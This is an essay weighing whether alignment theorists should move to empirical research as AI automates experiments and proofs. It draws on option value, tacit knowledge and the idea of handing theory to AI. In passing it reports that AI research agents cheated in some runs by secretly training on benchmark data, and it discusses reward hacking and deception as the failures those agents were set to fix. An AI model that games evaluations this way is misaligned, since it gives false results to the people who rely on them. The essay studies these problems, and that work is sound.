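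The gap is wider at 80% success than at 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% the horizon on real work inside OpenAI was about twelve minutes, 133 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied for September. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic's agents may be well ahead of OpenAI's. Even so, a newcomer shouldn't expect to give an agent a week's research and trust the results.

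Agents can now write much of the code that the mathematician would have spent a year learning to write, but she still has to work out which of their results to believe. If half of an agent's attempts at an afternoon's research fail, some of the failures will look like interesting findings. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but it can't check in the same way whether an experiment measured what she intended. The need to judge results is probably why experienced engineers gain more from these tools than beginners do, as MATS's interviewees observed. Retraining in three months looked optimistic. It now seems plausible if she wants to run her own experiments, but probably not if she wants another team to hire her.

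### AI as a rival experimenter

The AI agents that would help a theorist run experiments can also run them without her. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (gaming a measure instead of doing what the user wants). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that made the model significantly less capable. The agents could see one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

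Chen's team scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking but only 26% for sycophancy. These methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had not seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

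Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour cost about $130, while one researcher at $150 an hour cost up to $1,200. The $4 covers only the use of Claude. For an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* put the cost including training at $22 an agent-hour. At that rate, the agents' total would be about $700.

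The comparison is biased in the agents' favor, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while each person had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Another result is harder to dismiss. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, so on these problems an experienced researcher's suggestion made no measurable difference.

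An Iterator's job is close to what these agents do. If the mathematician spent a year learning to tune training methods against known benchmarks, she would be competing with software that can do the same tuning overnight. But the study depended on people having found several benchmarks that tested the same failure in different ways, because the agents' improvements didn't generalise when they worked on only one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

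Checking the agents also takes work. About 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored involved cheating, such as secretly training on benchmark data. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact, including runs that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions, and the scores that agents were told to raise often did not reflect the purpose of the task.

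### Judging what is worth doing

Those agents had a numerical measure to improve, but much of alignment research has none, and someone has to decide which ideas deserve computing time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can help with that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for empirical safety research, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5, discussed in pairs and scored again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored confidently and at least two points apart. Other researchers would prefer the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

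With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so a score of 60% could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agent ability. Being good at other work doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement, though the test is too small to rank the models.

Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent around ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web, so neither had given a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The test is reasonable evidence that current models judge research worse than experts who have talked it over, but one expert's quick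 opinion may not be much better than a model's.

METR found a similar weakness on different tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are close to conceptual research, and the second is close to the daily work of a philosopher in alignment.

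These weaknesses matter more if people rely on AI research to decide whether a system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce badly misleading safety cases (arguments that a system is safe to use) even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. A person who can spot a bad argument in a safety case could be valuable even if she does no theoretical or empirical research herself.

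### How the Riemann proof divided the work

AI has changed proof more than any other part of a theorist's work. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but Claude got only a partial result. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated checking to 60 other agents, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work to understand what was new in it.

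One of them was Levent Alpöge, who released a full proof in November, less than three months later. Maynard may have been right about the August methods, but the proof shows that a negative verdict on one approach is a poor guide to the next few months. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

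The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two expert groups confirmed it within a day, but understanding it is taking longer. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge is still absorbing the mathematics the proof uses, and that he called an AI-written version in ordinary language, more than 250,000 pages long, unreadable. He plans to write a proper version once he can simplify the argument.

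A human steered early on, AI did more and more of the proving, and a human is now trying to understand the result. But nobody had to decide what to prove, because Riemann had stated the conjecture 167 years earlier. Alignment theorists often don't yet have a precise statement to prove. For the program choosing between five and ten dollars, they lack a definition of what would happen if it acted otherwise, and an AI that can prove almost anything is no help until someone proposes one.

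In a LessWrong discussion after an AI solved another famous problem, this one about fluid flow, several people argued that AI mathematics still lacked new concepts. One said that readers of great mathematics have to learn new ways of thinking, whereas experts could follow AI's results immediately using what they already knew. The Riemann proof weakens that argument, since even its co-discoverer is still learning from it. That could be because the proof contains new ideas or because it combines an enormous number of old ones. It will be easier to tell which once somebody writes a readable version.

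### What cheap proof does for alignment theory

Faster proofs should help most with testing definitions. Suppose the mathematician has ten candidate definitions of what would happen if the program choosing between five and ten dollars took the ten. She can now ask an AI to search under each definition for a proof that the program takes the five. Finding the flaw in one definition by hand might have taken her weeks, and she can now discard several in an afternoon. AI is also good at finding counterexamples. Over the summer, Anthropic's Fable model found one to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry.

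A definition that survives these tests may still be wrong. Turner later came to doubt his power-seeking papers, though not their proofs. Today's tools might have helped him finish the theorems much faster, but he might still have regretted the papers.

In May 2026, Yudhister Kumar made a broader case for using proofs that AI makes easy to produce. Kumar expected AI to outdo all but perhaps one expert on any well-specified mathematical problem by early 2027, and thought it was improving much faster at mathematics than at AI research. This would create a period, Kumar argued, in which people's ability to verify and understand AI systems grew faster than the systems' capabilities, and few people were preparing for it. Kumar cited an AI-generated estimate that the organisations working on formal methods for safety had received $105–145 million in total, and thought almost nobody was building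 tools that could turn $100 million of computing into useful safety theorems.

Kumar thinks proof helps safety more than capabilities because safety work leaves less room for failure. A company can make a model more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, without knowing why. But a safety method for a very powerful system may have to work the first time, which is when theory is most useful. Theory has also done little for deep learning in the past twenty years. Kumar's main exception was muP, a method for choosing training settings on a small model that carry over to a large one.

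Half of Kumar's forecast has held up well, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before the date Kumar gave. The other half looks weaker. When Kumar wrote, the AI Futures Project's median for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, but the group now expects one in 2027. If that is right, mathematics could be ahead for about a year instead of nearly two.

Critics replied that the hard step comes earlier, in turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a precise mathematical one. They thought this was usually most of the work and that nobody knows a general method for it. One thought there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with powerful AI. Another said that alignment needed better concepts more than guarantees. Kumar largely agreed about concepts but answered that people find them faster when they can test each attempt with little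 effort, and that problems differ in how far they are from a precise statement. The problem of breaking a neural network into understandable circuits is fairly close to one, while the question of whether different moral views would converge on reflection is so far from one that formal tools probably can't help yet.

Theory might also make AI more capable. A commenter suggested that a full understanding of singular learning theory, which Murfet applies to neural networks, could lead to training methods that reach good solutions faster. Theory hasn't contributed much to capabilities so far, but theorems used to be hard to produce, and companies would now be able to get proofs as easily as everyone else. Kumar's argument is therefore stronger for theorems about a particular safety question, such as whether a monitoring program can miss a certain kind of attack, than for general theories of how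 networks learn.

### Ana's choice with AI tools

Ana's example shows how these effects combine. If she has three years left and a unit of theory is worth 0.3 units of empirical work, she produces the equivalent of 5.4 empirical units by staying in theory. By switching, she produces 8 if retraining takes a year and 11 if it takes three months, which leaves her 2.75 years for experiments. The shorter retraining raises the break-even value of a unit of theory from 0.44 to 0.61. On the schedule used earlier, in which theory's value grows with the time left, she should now switch if she has between about three months and 6.4 years, compared with 1.2 to 5.4 years when retraining took a year. The 40% loss from changing field was enough to keep her in theory with a year of retraining, but with three months she would still produce 6.6 units by switching, more than the 5.4 from staying.

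But agents would have done some of her experiments anyway. If they would have done half of them, she adds only 5.5 units, and the advantage of switching almost disappears.

Now suppose AI can prove theorems using almost no time or money, and that Ana used to spend two-thirds of her theory time on proofs and a third on finding definitions and interpreting the theorems. If she keeps proving things by hand, only her work on definitions and interpretation adds anything, so her contribution falls from 6 units a year to 2. If she leaves the proofs to AI and spends the whole year on definitions and interpretation, she finishes three times as much theory as before, or 18 units.

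| Assumptions, with three years left | Stays in theory | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| One year of retraining | 5.4 | 8 |
| Three months of retraining | 5.4 | 11 |
| Also, agents would have done half her experiments | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Also, AI proves theorems, but Ana still proves by hand | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, but Ana leaves all proofs to AI | 16.2 | 5.5 |

The last row is optimistic. She may not find three times as many good definitions in three times as many hours, and a unit of theory may be worth less when there is much more of it. If its value also fell to a third, she would be back at 5.4. Even so, automated proof gives a theorist who is good at finding the right definition more reason to stay than before, provided she changes how she spends her time. A theorist whose strength is long, difficult proofs should move to empirical work under almost any of these assumptions.

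### Which human skills stay scarce, and for how long

People still seem to be better than AI at turning a vague worry into a question that can be settled with a theorem or a benchmark. The most direct evidence is the failed attempts at designing evaluations for METR and the off-target scores at Arcadia Impact. The evidence that people are better at choosing between research directions is thinner because it rests mainly on TASTE's 92 pairs. But OpenAI's researchers work as if this were true, with people still setting the priorities and deciding which ideas and results to pursue.

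Mathematicians are reaching similar conclusions about their own field. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that AI can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They argue that mathematicians should move away from a culture of ownership, in which careers depend on proving things first, towards understanding, judgement and communication. They think people will still be needed to pose and rank questions, and they name AI safety as one area where mathematicians might find work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, likewise recommends giving more credit for new questions and for turning AI proofs into readable mathematics.

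Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually be better than people at choosing questions too. Part of their answer is that mathematics exists to expand human understanding, so people will have a place in it whether humans or AI find the theorems. That is a good reason to keep mathematics departments open, but it doesn't apply to an alignment theorist with a deadline, whose understanding has to help somebody build or control an AI system. That understanding could help if companies need people who can tell whether a safety argument is sound, and if they listen to those people.

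Nobody has a trend line for judgement like the one for task length. If METR's doubling time held, in about ten months public models would reach tasks that take a person a working month, and in a little under two years they would reach tasks that take a working year. Both dates fall within the mathematician's three years. But these tasks have checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

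Companies have a strong commercial reason to close that gap. As the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out, ordinary science also needs conceptual work, so an AI that is bad at it will do disappointing science in any field. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system would presumably have to do some of the choosing itself.

Even the measurable trend has been hard to predict over a single year. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. In November, METR reported a figure of 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, which was close to her original guess.

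The mathematician shouldn't assume, then, that her judgement will stay scarce for three years. She can check without relying on forecasts. Every few months, she can give the best available model the definition she is stuck on and ask it to propose and test ten alternatives. As long as she can see why all ten miss the point, she still has something to add. Once she adopts the model's definitions more often than her own, she should reconsider how to spend the time she has left.

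## What is lost if the field stops doing theory

If powerful AI turns out to be further away than the mathematician expects, she can go back to theory, but the field might find that harder. If every theorist leaves, nobody remains to train newcomers or explain why earlier ideas failed, and the field may have to start again just when it has time for theory. So premise 5 of the argument for switching, that the field loses little when theorists leave, could be false even if theory is useless on short timelines.

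### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open while learning which option is right. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to wild land, which people can build on at any time but can't easily restore.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. Counting only the years after that, the dam would be worth 10, and the wild valley would be worth either 16 or nothing, with equal chances. In ten years the government will know which. If it had to choose now, it would build the dam, because 10 is more than the valley's average value of 8. If it waits, it can keep the valley when the valley is worth 16 and build the dam otherwise, for an average of 13. Waiting adds 3, so the government should wait if it would lose less than 3 by going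 ten years without a dam.

A later paper by Fisher, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), gives the general formula. If *D* and *P* are the future values of developing the land and preserving it, and E stands for the average, the option value is

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives (13 in the example), and the second is the result of choosing before it arrives (10). The difference is never negative, because someone who gets news can always ignore it.

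The formula also applies to people who don't mind risk, so option value differs from ordinary diversification. An investor who owns shares in an umbrella maker and an ice cream maker lowers her risk even if she never looks at them again. A funder could likewise back both theory and experiments because either might fail. But backing both has option value only if somebody will later learn something and change course because of it.

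Option value does not justify refusing to decide. Keeping an option open takes time and resources now, so whoever provides them should be able to say what news they are waiting for and what they will do when it comes. A theorist who spends a year undecided between theory and empirical work may have nothing to show for it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same reasoning for companies in their book *Investment under Uncertainty*. An irreversible investment uses up the option to wait, so its expected returns should exceed its cost by at least the value of that option. Managers usually learn to invest if the expected returns exceed the cost, which ignores the option's value because it compares investing today only with never investing.

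Closing something down can be irreversible too. In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (1995), Dixit and Pindyck note that when prices fell sharply for many American farmers and metal producers in the mid-1980s, most of them stayed in business. If a plant had closed, its skilled workers would have scattered to other industries and places, and bringing them back after prices recovered would have been expensive.

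These two versions of option value differ slightly. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning if we preserve the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving it. A decision about theory needs the net value, so we have to subtract what the field gives up to keep theory going.

Keeping theory going has option value only if timelines are uncertain, news about them arrives in time to act on, and leaving theory is hard to reverse. The OECD stresses the chance to learn in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, because uncertainty and irreversibility don't justify waiting if nobody will know more afterwards.

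### A community worth 100 or 60

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that timelines are long, about fifteen years. If they are, a theory community that the field had kept would be worth 100, and one it had to rebuild from nothing would be worth 60. If timelines are short, theory is worth nothing either way. Keeping the community until the field knows whether timelines are long or short means that its members forgo experiments worth 6.

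With a 0.3 chance of long timelines, the option value of keeping the theory community is 0.3 × (100 − 60) = 12. The field gives up 6 to keep it, so the net gain is 6. Keeping the community breaks even when the chance of long timelines is 6/40, or 15%. But if rebuilding it later loses only 10 instead of 40, the option value is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than the 6 given up, and the field should stop doing theory.

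| Value lost by rebuilding | Option value | Net gain from keeping theory | Break-even chance of long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 6 | 15% |
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | −3 | 60% |

The result also depends on the field learning how long timelines are before it decides whether to expand theory. Suppose expanding means giving up experiments worth 50, and that the figures of 100 and 60 already allow for this. If the field had to decide without knowing, expanding would have a 30% chance of gaining 100 and a 70% chance of losing 50, for an average loss of 5. It would do better not to expand, and it would have given up 6 for a community it never used.

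The next few years will provide evidence about timelines, because AI will either take over research in that time or it won't. But this evidence may be hard to recognise. Someone who expects powerful AI in three years may, three years later, still think it is three years away, and so never decide that timelines are long. The field could guard against this by setting a test in advance. For example, funders could agree to expand theory if AI companies still rely on human researchers at the end of 2030.

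This argument doesn't apply in the same way to the mathematician's own choice. While she keeps doing theory, she uses up the time she would need to retrain, so she keeps the option of theory but loses the option of empirical work. The field can keep both options if some theorists stay and others move.

### Skills that written records don't preserve

Whether rebuilding would lose 40 or 10 depends partly on how much of a theorist's knowledge is written down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), distinguishes *explicit knowledge*, which people can write down and copy, from *tacit knowledge*, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they can't fully put into words. If people stop practising a tacit skill and train no successors, it can die out,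 and recovering it may be as hard as acquiring it was the first time.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Weapons designers told them that a newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but couldn't put the knowledge into words.

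History partly supports the designers. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists with Stalin's full backing took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

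This evidence has weaknesses, some of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the four years. Five countries besides the United States were known to have tested a bomb by 1995, and all five seem to have succeeded the first time, which would be surprising if the craft were almost impossible to learn without a teacher. Some of the American designers were also resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to call their judgement irreplaceable.

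The theory behind the atomic bomb survived rather well on paper. Undergraduates at Princeton and MIT later drafted roughly workable designs from unclassified documents. Much of the difficulty was in practical tasks, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles and setting it off at every point almost simultaneously. If alignment is similar, a break would damage experimental skill more than theory.

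Theorists have tacit knowledge of their own. When the physicists at Los Alamos turned to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium, their work "suffered from being too formal and mathematical". They were some of the best physicists in the world, but the problem was in fluid dynamics, which most of them didn't know well. Conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in the field, gave them most of the simple physical intuitions they needed.

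An experienced alignment theorist may be able to do the same for a newcomer. The newcomer can read why the program that chooses between five and ten dollars goes wrong, but papers rarely describe all the repairs people tried and dropped. Some of the record is private because MIRI decided in 2018 not to publish most of its new results by default. Theorists could reduce this loss by writing up their failures before they leave, though the designer's abandoned textbook suggests they wouldn't capture everything.

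A few years is also a short time for a skill to disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a gap of about two generations, by which time nearly everyone who had designed a bomb would be dead. If alignment theory stopped for three years, almost all its practitioners would still be alive and available to consult.

Jobs and institutions could disappear much sooner than the skill itself. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that giving up nuclear weapons irreversibly means dismantling institutions and networks of expertise as well as letting tacit knowledge erode. A theory community likewise needs employers, supervisors and funders who can recognise good work. Without them, people who still have the skill may have nowhere to use it.

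### Soares on serial and parallel research

Even if nobody forgets anything, a break from theory loses time. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that some alignment research is *serial*, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, so extra people can't finish it sooner, while other research is *parallel*, meaning that many people can divide it up.

In his simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and, with enough people, do them all at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If powerful AI is 26 years away and something brings it two years closer, researchers can't finish the 25-year pieces in time, however much of the other work they complete.

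Soares considered research on how current models behave mostly parallel, but theory and the search for the right concepts mostly serial. He doubted that anyone could produce something like general relativity without years of rethinking the basic ideas. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts, finds better ones.

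Soares was criticising people who speed up AI in return for some progress on alignment, not proposing a policy for theorists who expect short timelines. But if he is right that theory is mostly serial, stopping it for three years delays the result by three years, and hiring more people later doesn't make up for that. A small group could also do the serial steps about as fast as a large one. If theory is mostly parallel, a small group would make little progress in three years and would be useful mainly because it could train others.

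These possibilities help interpret the figures of 100 and 60. Suppose the value of theory is proportional to the years of progress it makes, and reaches 100 after fifteen years. If the field stops for three years and then needs another three to recover its old pace, it has nine years of progress left, worth 60. If it recovers at once, it has twelve, worth 80, and the loss of 20 is the break-even point in the table. If extra people can make up for the missing years and the only delay is eighteen months of rebuilding, the loss is 10. So, at a cost of 6 and a 30% chance of long timelines, theory is worth keeping if a break would set it back by more than three years.

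Taken literally, though, Soares's model counts against theory even on long timelines, because work that takes 25 years won't be finished in fifteen. It would also narrowly miss 2050, the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and Soares thought 25 years was optimistic. Keeping theory for the sake of serial work makes sense only if the work is too long for a short timeline but fits within a long one, or if unfinished theory is useful. Some work does fall in that range. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration to the final equations of general relativity.

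The distinction may also matter less once AI does some of the thinking. Adding people doesn't speed up work in which each idea depends on the one before, but AI might, if it gets through each step faster than a person does.

### How quickly theory could start again

A rebuilt community would start ahead of the first one because it could build on published work. Garrabrant's group published logical induction with full proofs, and theorists have discussed embedded agency at length on public forums. A newcomer can ask an AI model to explain any step of an old paper, work through a small example, or find where a later argument contradicts it. Models seem to be worse at judging which research is worth doing, so they would probably be better at teaching the papers than at advising newcomers on which open problems to try.

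The field would also have no trouble finding mathematicians. Resolution's learning theory team reportedly had more applicants than it could handle. Supervisors would be scarcer, but MIRI's history suggests that a small group can manage with few. MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, when hardly anyone else worked on alignment, and published logical induction three years later. A new group with that work to read should be able to become productive in less than three years.

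The closest thing to a test of whether a theory team can be rebuilt is MIRI's former agent foundations team, part of which regrouped at Resolution about two years after leaving MIRI. They needed an employer with money, but they didn't have to wait for a new generation of researchers. However, Garrabrant and others had carried on as independent researchers in between, so this was an easier test than if they had all spent those two years training language models.

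Christiano and Hilton both went back to theory after several years at OpenAI. Neither seems to have lost the ability to do it, and their time with real models may have helped them choose better problems. But we are much less likely to hear about people who tried to return and couldn't.

An alignment theorist who returns to theory after three years away will be out of practice, and nobody has measured how long she would need to recover. If every other theorist had left too, very little new theory would have been done in her absence.

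But she may not want to return. In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, Dixit and Pindyck describe a similar reluctance among foreign exporters. The dollar gained about 50% between mid-1980 and the end of 1984, which made it much easier for them to sell to Americans, but imports didn't rise substantially until early 1983. By the end of 1987 the dollar had lost nearly all of that gain, but imports didn't fall for another two years. Companies that had paid to enter the American market accepted losses for a while in case conditions improved.

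Former theorists would be in the same position. They would have spent months retraining, and many would have good salaries and experiments under way. Even after learning that timelines were long, they might wait a year or two before returning to theory. Reassembling a team is harder than bringing back any one member. If three collaborators each have an even chance of returning, independently of one another, the chance that all three return is one in eight.

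A loss of 40 looks too high for theory whose results are already on paper and whose methods most mathematicians know. Conceptual research has more to lose, because much of the skill is recognising a bad definition early, which is hard to learn from papers. A loss of 10 would be right only if people returned promptly and extra researchers could make up for the missed years, which seems optimistic for either kind of work. A reasonable guess is about 20, which makes theory barely worth keeping if that means giving up 6, but clearly worth keeping if it means giving up 3. The argument therefore supports keeping a small community more strongly than a large one.

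### If short timelines end in disaster

An option on long timelines keeps its value even if short timelines would end in a disaster that left nobody to use it. The calculation already gives theory no value in the 70% of cases where timelines are short. The other 30% are alternative futures in which powerful AI hasn't arrived yet, so theorists in them don't depend on experimenters having prevented an early catastrophe.

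A better version of the objection is that keeping theorists on theory is also irreversible, because experiments that nobody runs before powerful AI arrives can't be run afterwards. If those experiments matter only when timelines are short, an average loss of 6 across all futures means a loss of about 8.6 in each future with short timelines. Assuming that rebuilding theory loses 40, the field would do better to give up theory if the loss in those futures were above about 17. If rebuilding loses 20, the limit falls to about 8.6, the same as the estimated loss.

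Experiments by retrained theorists could be worth that much if one result at the right moment prevented a catastrophe. That seems less likely for the average retrained theorist, who would compete with thousands of junior experimenters for a limited number of supervisors. An unaligned system could be just as destructive in fifteen years as in three, so the stakes alone don't justify ignoring the longer timeline.

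Governments could also turn a short timeline into a long one. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that timelines are long for technical reasons, which is below the 15% break-even point. If governments would halt development for many years in one in ten of the other cases, the total chance of a long timeline rises to 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 19%, and theory is worth keeping. On these numbers, someone who is confident that AI companies could build powerful AI in three years might still want theory to continue, because governments might stop the companies from building it.

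The pause would have to be long to matter, because six extra months would barely help work that takes eight years. It might also come with warning, since countries often negotiate for years before they agree to restrict a technology. Theorists could start returning during the talks, which would reduce the value of having kept a community together.

People who want a pause can also reasonably give up theory if they expect little from it even with more time. Suppose a living community would be worth only 20 on long timelines, and a rebuilt one 12. The option value is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, well below the 6 given up to keep the community going. Even if a long pause were certain, the option value would be only 8. MIRI's leaders may have reasoned roughly this way when they parted with the team. Two years earlier, Soares had written that agent foundations deserved far more effort, although he guessed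 that it wouldn't work.

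## Leaving unfinished theory for AI systems to continue

Premise 2 of the argument for switching is that theoretical research will pay off too late to affect how people build and control powerful AI. The option-value calculation used this premise to set the value of theory to zero under short timelines. But the mathematician's ten-year programme is too slow only if people have to finish it. After three years, she might pass the remaining seven years of work to AI systems that do research faster than she can.

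### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued for this kind of hand-off in four steps in a short LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*.

1. AI systems may soon do alignment research, at first with people and later by themselves.
2. Somebody has to choose what they work on. People can point them at an existing line of research, even a hopelessly incomplete one. Without one, people have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.
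3. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI along it and judge whether it deserves the effort.
4. Partial progress therefore has value even if people alone would need decades to finish.

Nesov had agent foundations and decision theory particularly in mind, because research on models' inner workings and on controlling untrusted AI is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

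The argument doesn't depend on long timelines. Someone certain that AI will outdo human researchers by 2028 could accept all four steps. It does require some time between the arrival of AI that can do alignment research and the point when more powerful AI makes that research useless, but a few months might be enough.

Step 1 looks stronger now than when Nesov wrote, because AI agents have since beaten experienced researchers at fixing measurable alignment failures. The same experiment casts some doubt on step 3, because agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which is the kind Nesov has in mind. Models' poor record at choosing between research proposals suggests human direction would help more in such research, but nobody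 has tested this directly.

### How much an early start is worth

Suppose AI can do the mathematician's research twenty times as fast as she can. If she stops now, AI will need six months to finish her ten-year programme. If she works for another three years first, it will need a little over four months. Her three years of work save less than two months, or eleven days if AI is a hundred times as fast.

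A commenter on Nesov's post compared leaving unfinished theory for AI to research on ageing, where people can collect data now for AI to use later. But AI can't speed up ageing, whereas it may be able to do most of a theorist's thinking very quickly. So if unfinished theory is worth leaving behind, that is mainly because it leads AI in a direction it wouldn't otherwise have taken, or helps people judge what AI finds.

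Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, objected that every hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on experiments with current systems or on governance. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. In Ana's example, a unit of theory was worth one unit of empirical work with ten years left, so a tenfold loss would make it worth 0.1. If she kept doing theory as before, she would then produce the equivalent of 1.8 empirical units over three years. If she retrained in three months, she would produce 11, or 5.5 if agents would have done half her experiments anyway. If she left all her proofs to AI and finished three times as much theory, she would produce the equivalent of 5.4, nearly matching the lower figure.

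On this guess, theory keeps some value on short timelines, but usually not enough to make Ana stay. Nesov's argument also applies to theory that already exists, while her decision is about producing more of it. If she spends two months writing down what she knows and then three months retraining, she produces 10.3 empirical units instead of 11, so even someone who is about to switch loses little empirical output by leaving good notes.

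### If the framework is wrong

Charbel-Raphaël also doubted that agent foundations was heading in the right direction. If it isn't, handing it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas, and it might be better to give them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the aether as an example of a whole field being wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through this medium, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If physicists in 1880 had asked an AI to calculate the aether's density and stiffness, it might have produced a lot of correct mathematics about something that doesn't exist. An AI asked instead to explain a list of measurements of light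 could have dropped the aether.

A theorist can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by passing on the original question and the evidence, and by marking which parts of her framework are guesses. The Institute's researchers point out that copies of a model share their training, so their mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of separate people. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. A thousand copies might all accept a flawed framework for the same reason. Physicists had time to correct themselves, but a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

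### Who would run the research

AI will continue the mathematician's programme only if somebody tells it to and pays for the computing. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter on Nesov's post, argued that the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, would make this decision. Theorists would therefore need credibility and a widely accepted explanation of how their work would help.

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, disagreed. He argued that no company had a lasting lead, and that outsiders could run their own research as long as one company kept selling access to nearly the best models. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies whose AI was improving itself would keep most of their computing power for that, and that faster alignment research doesn't help if capabilities advance even faster. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their strongest models, and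 that once progress speeds up, a model ninety days behind the best could be far less capable.

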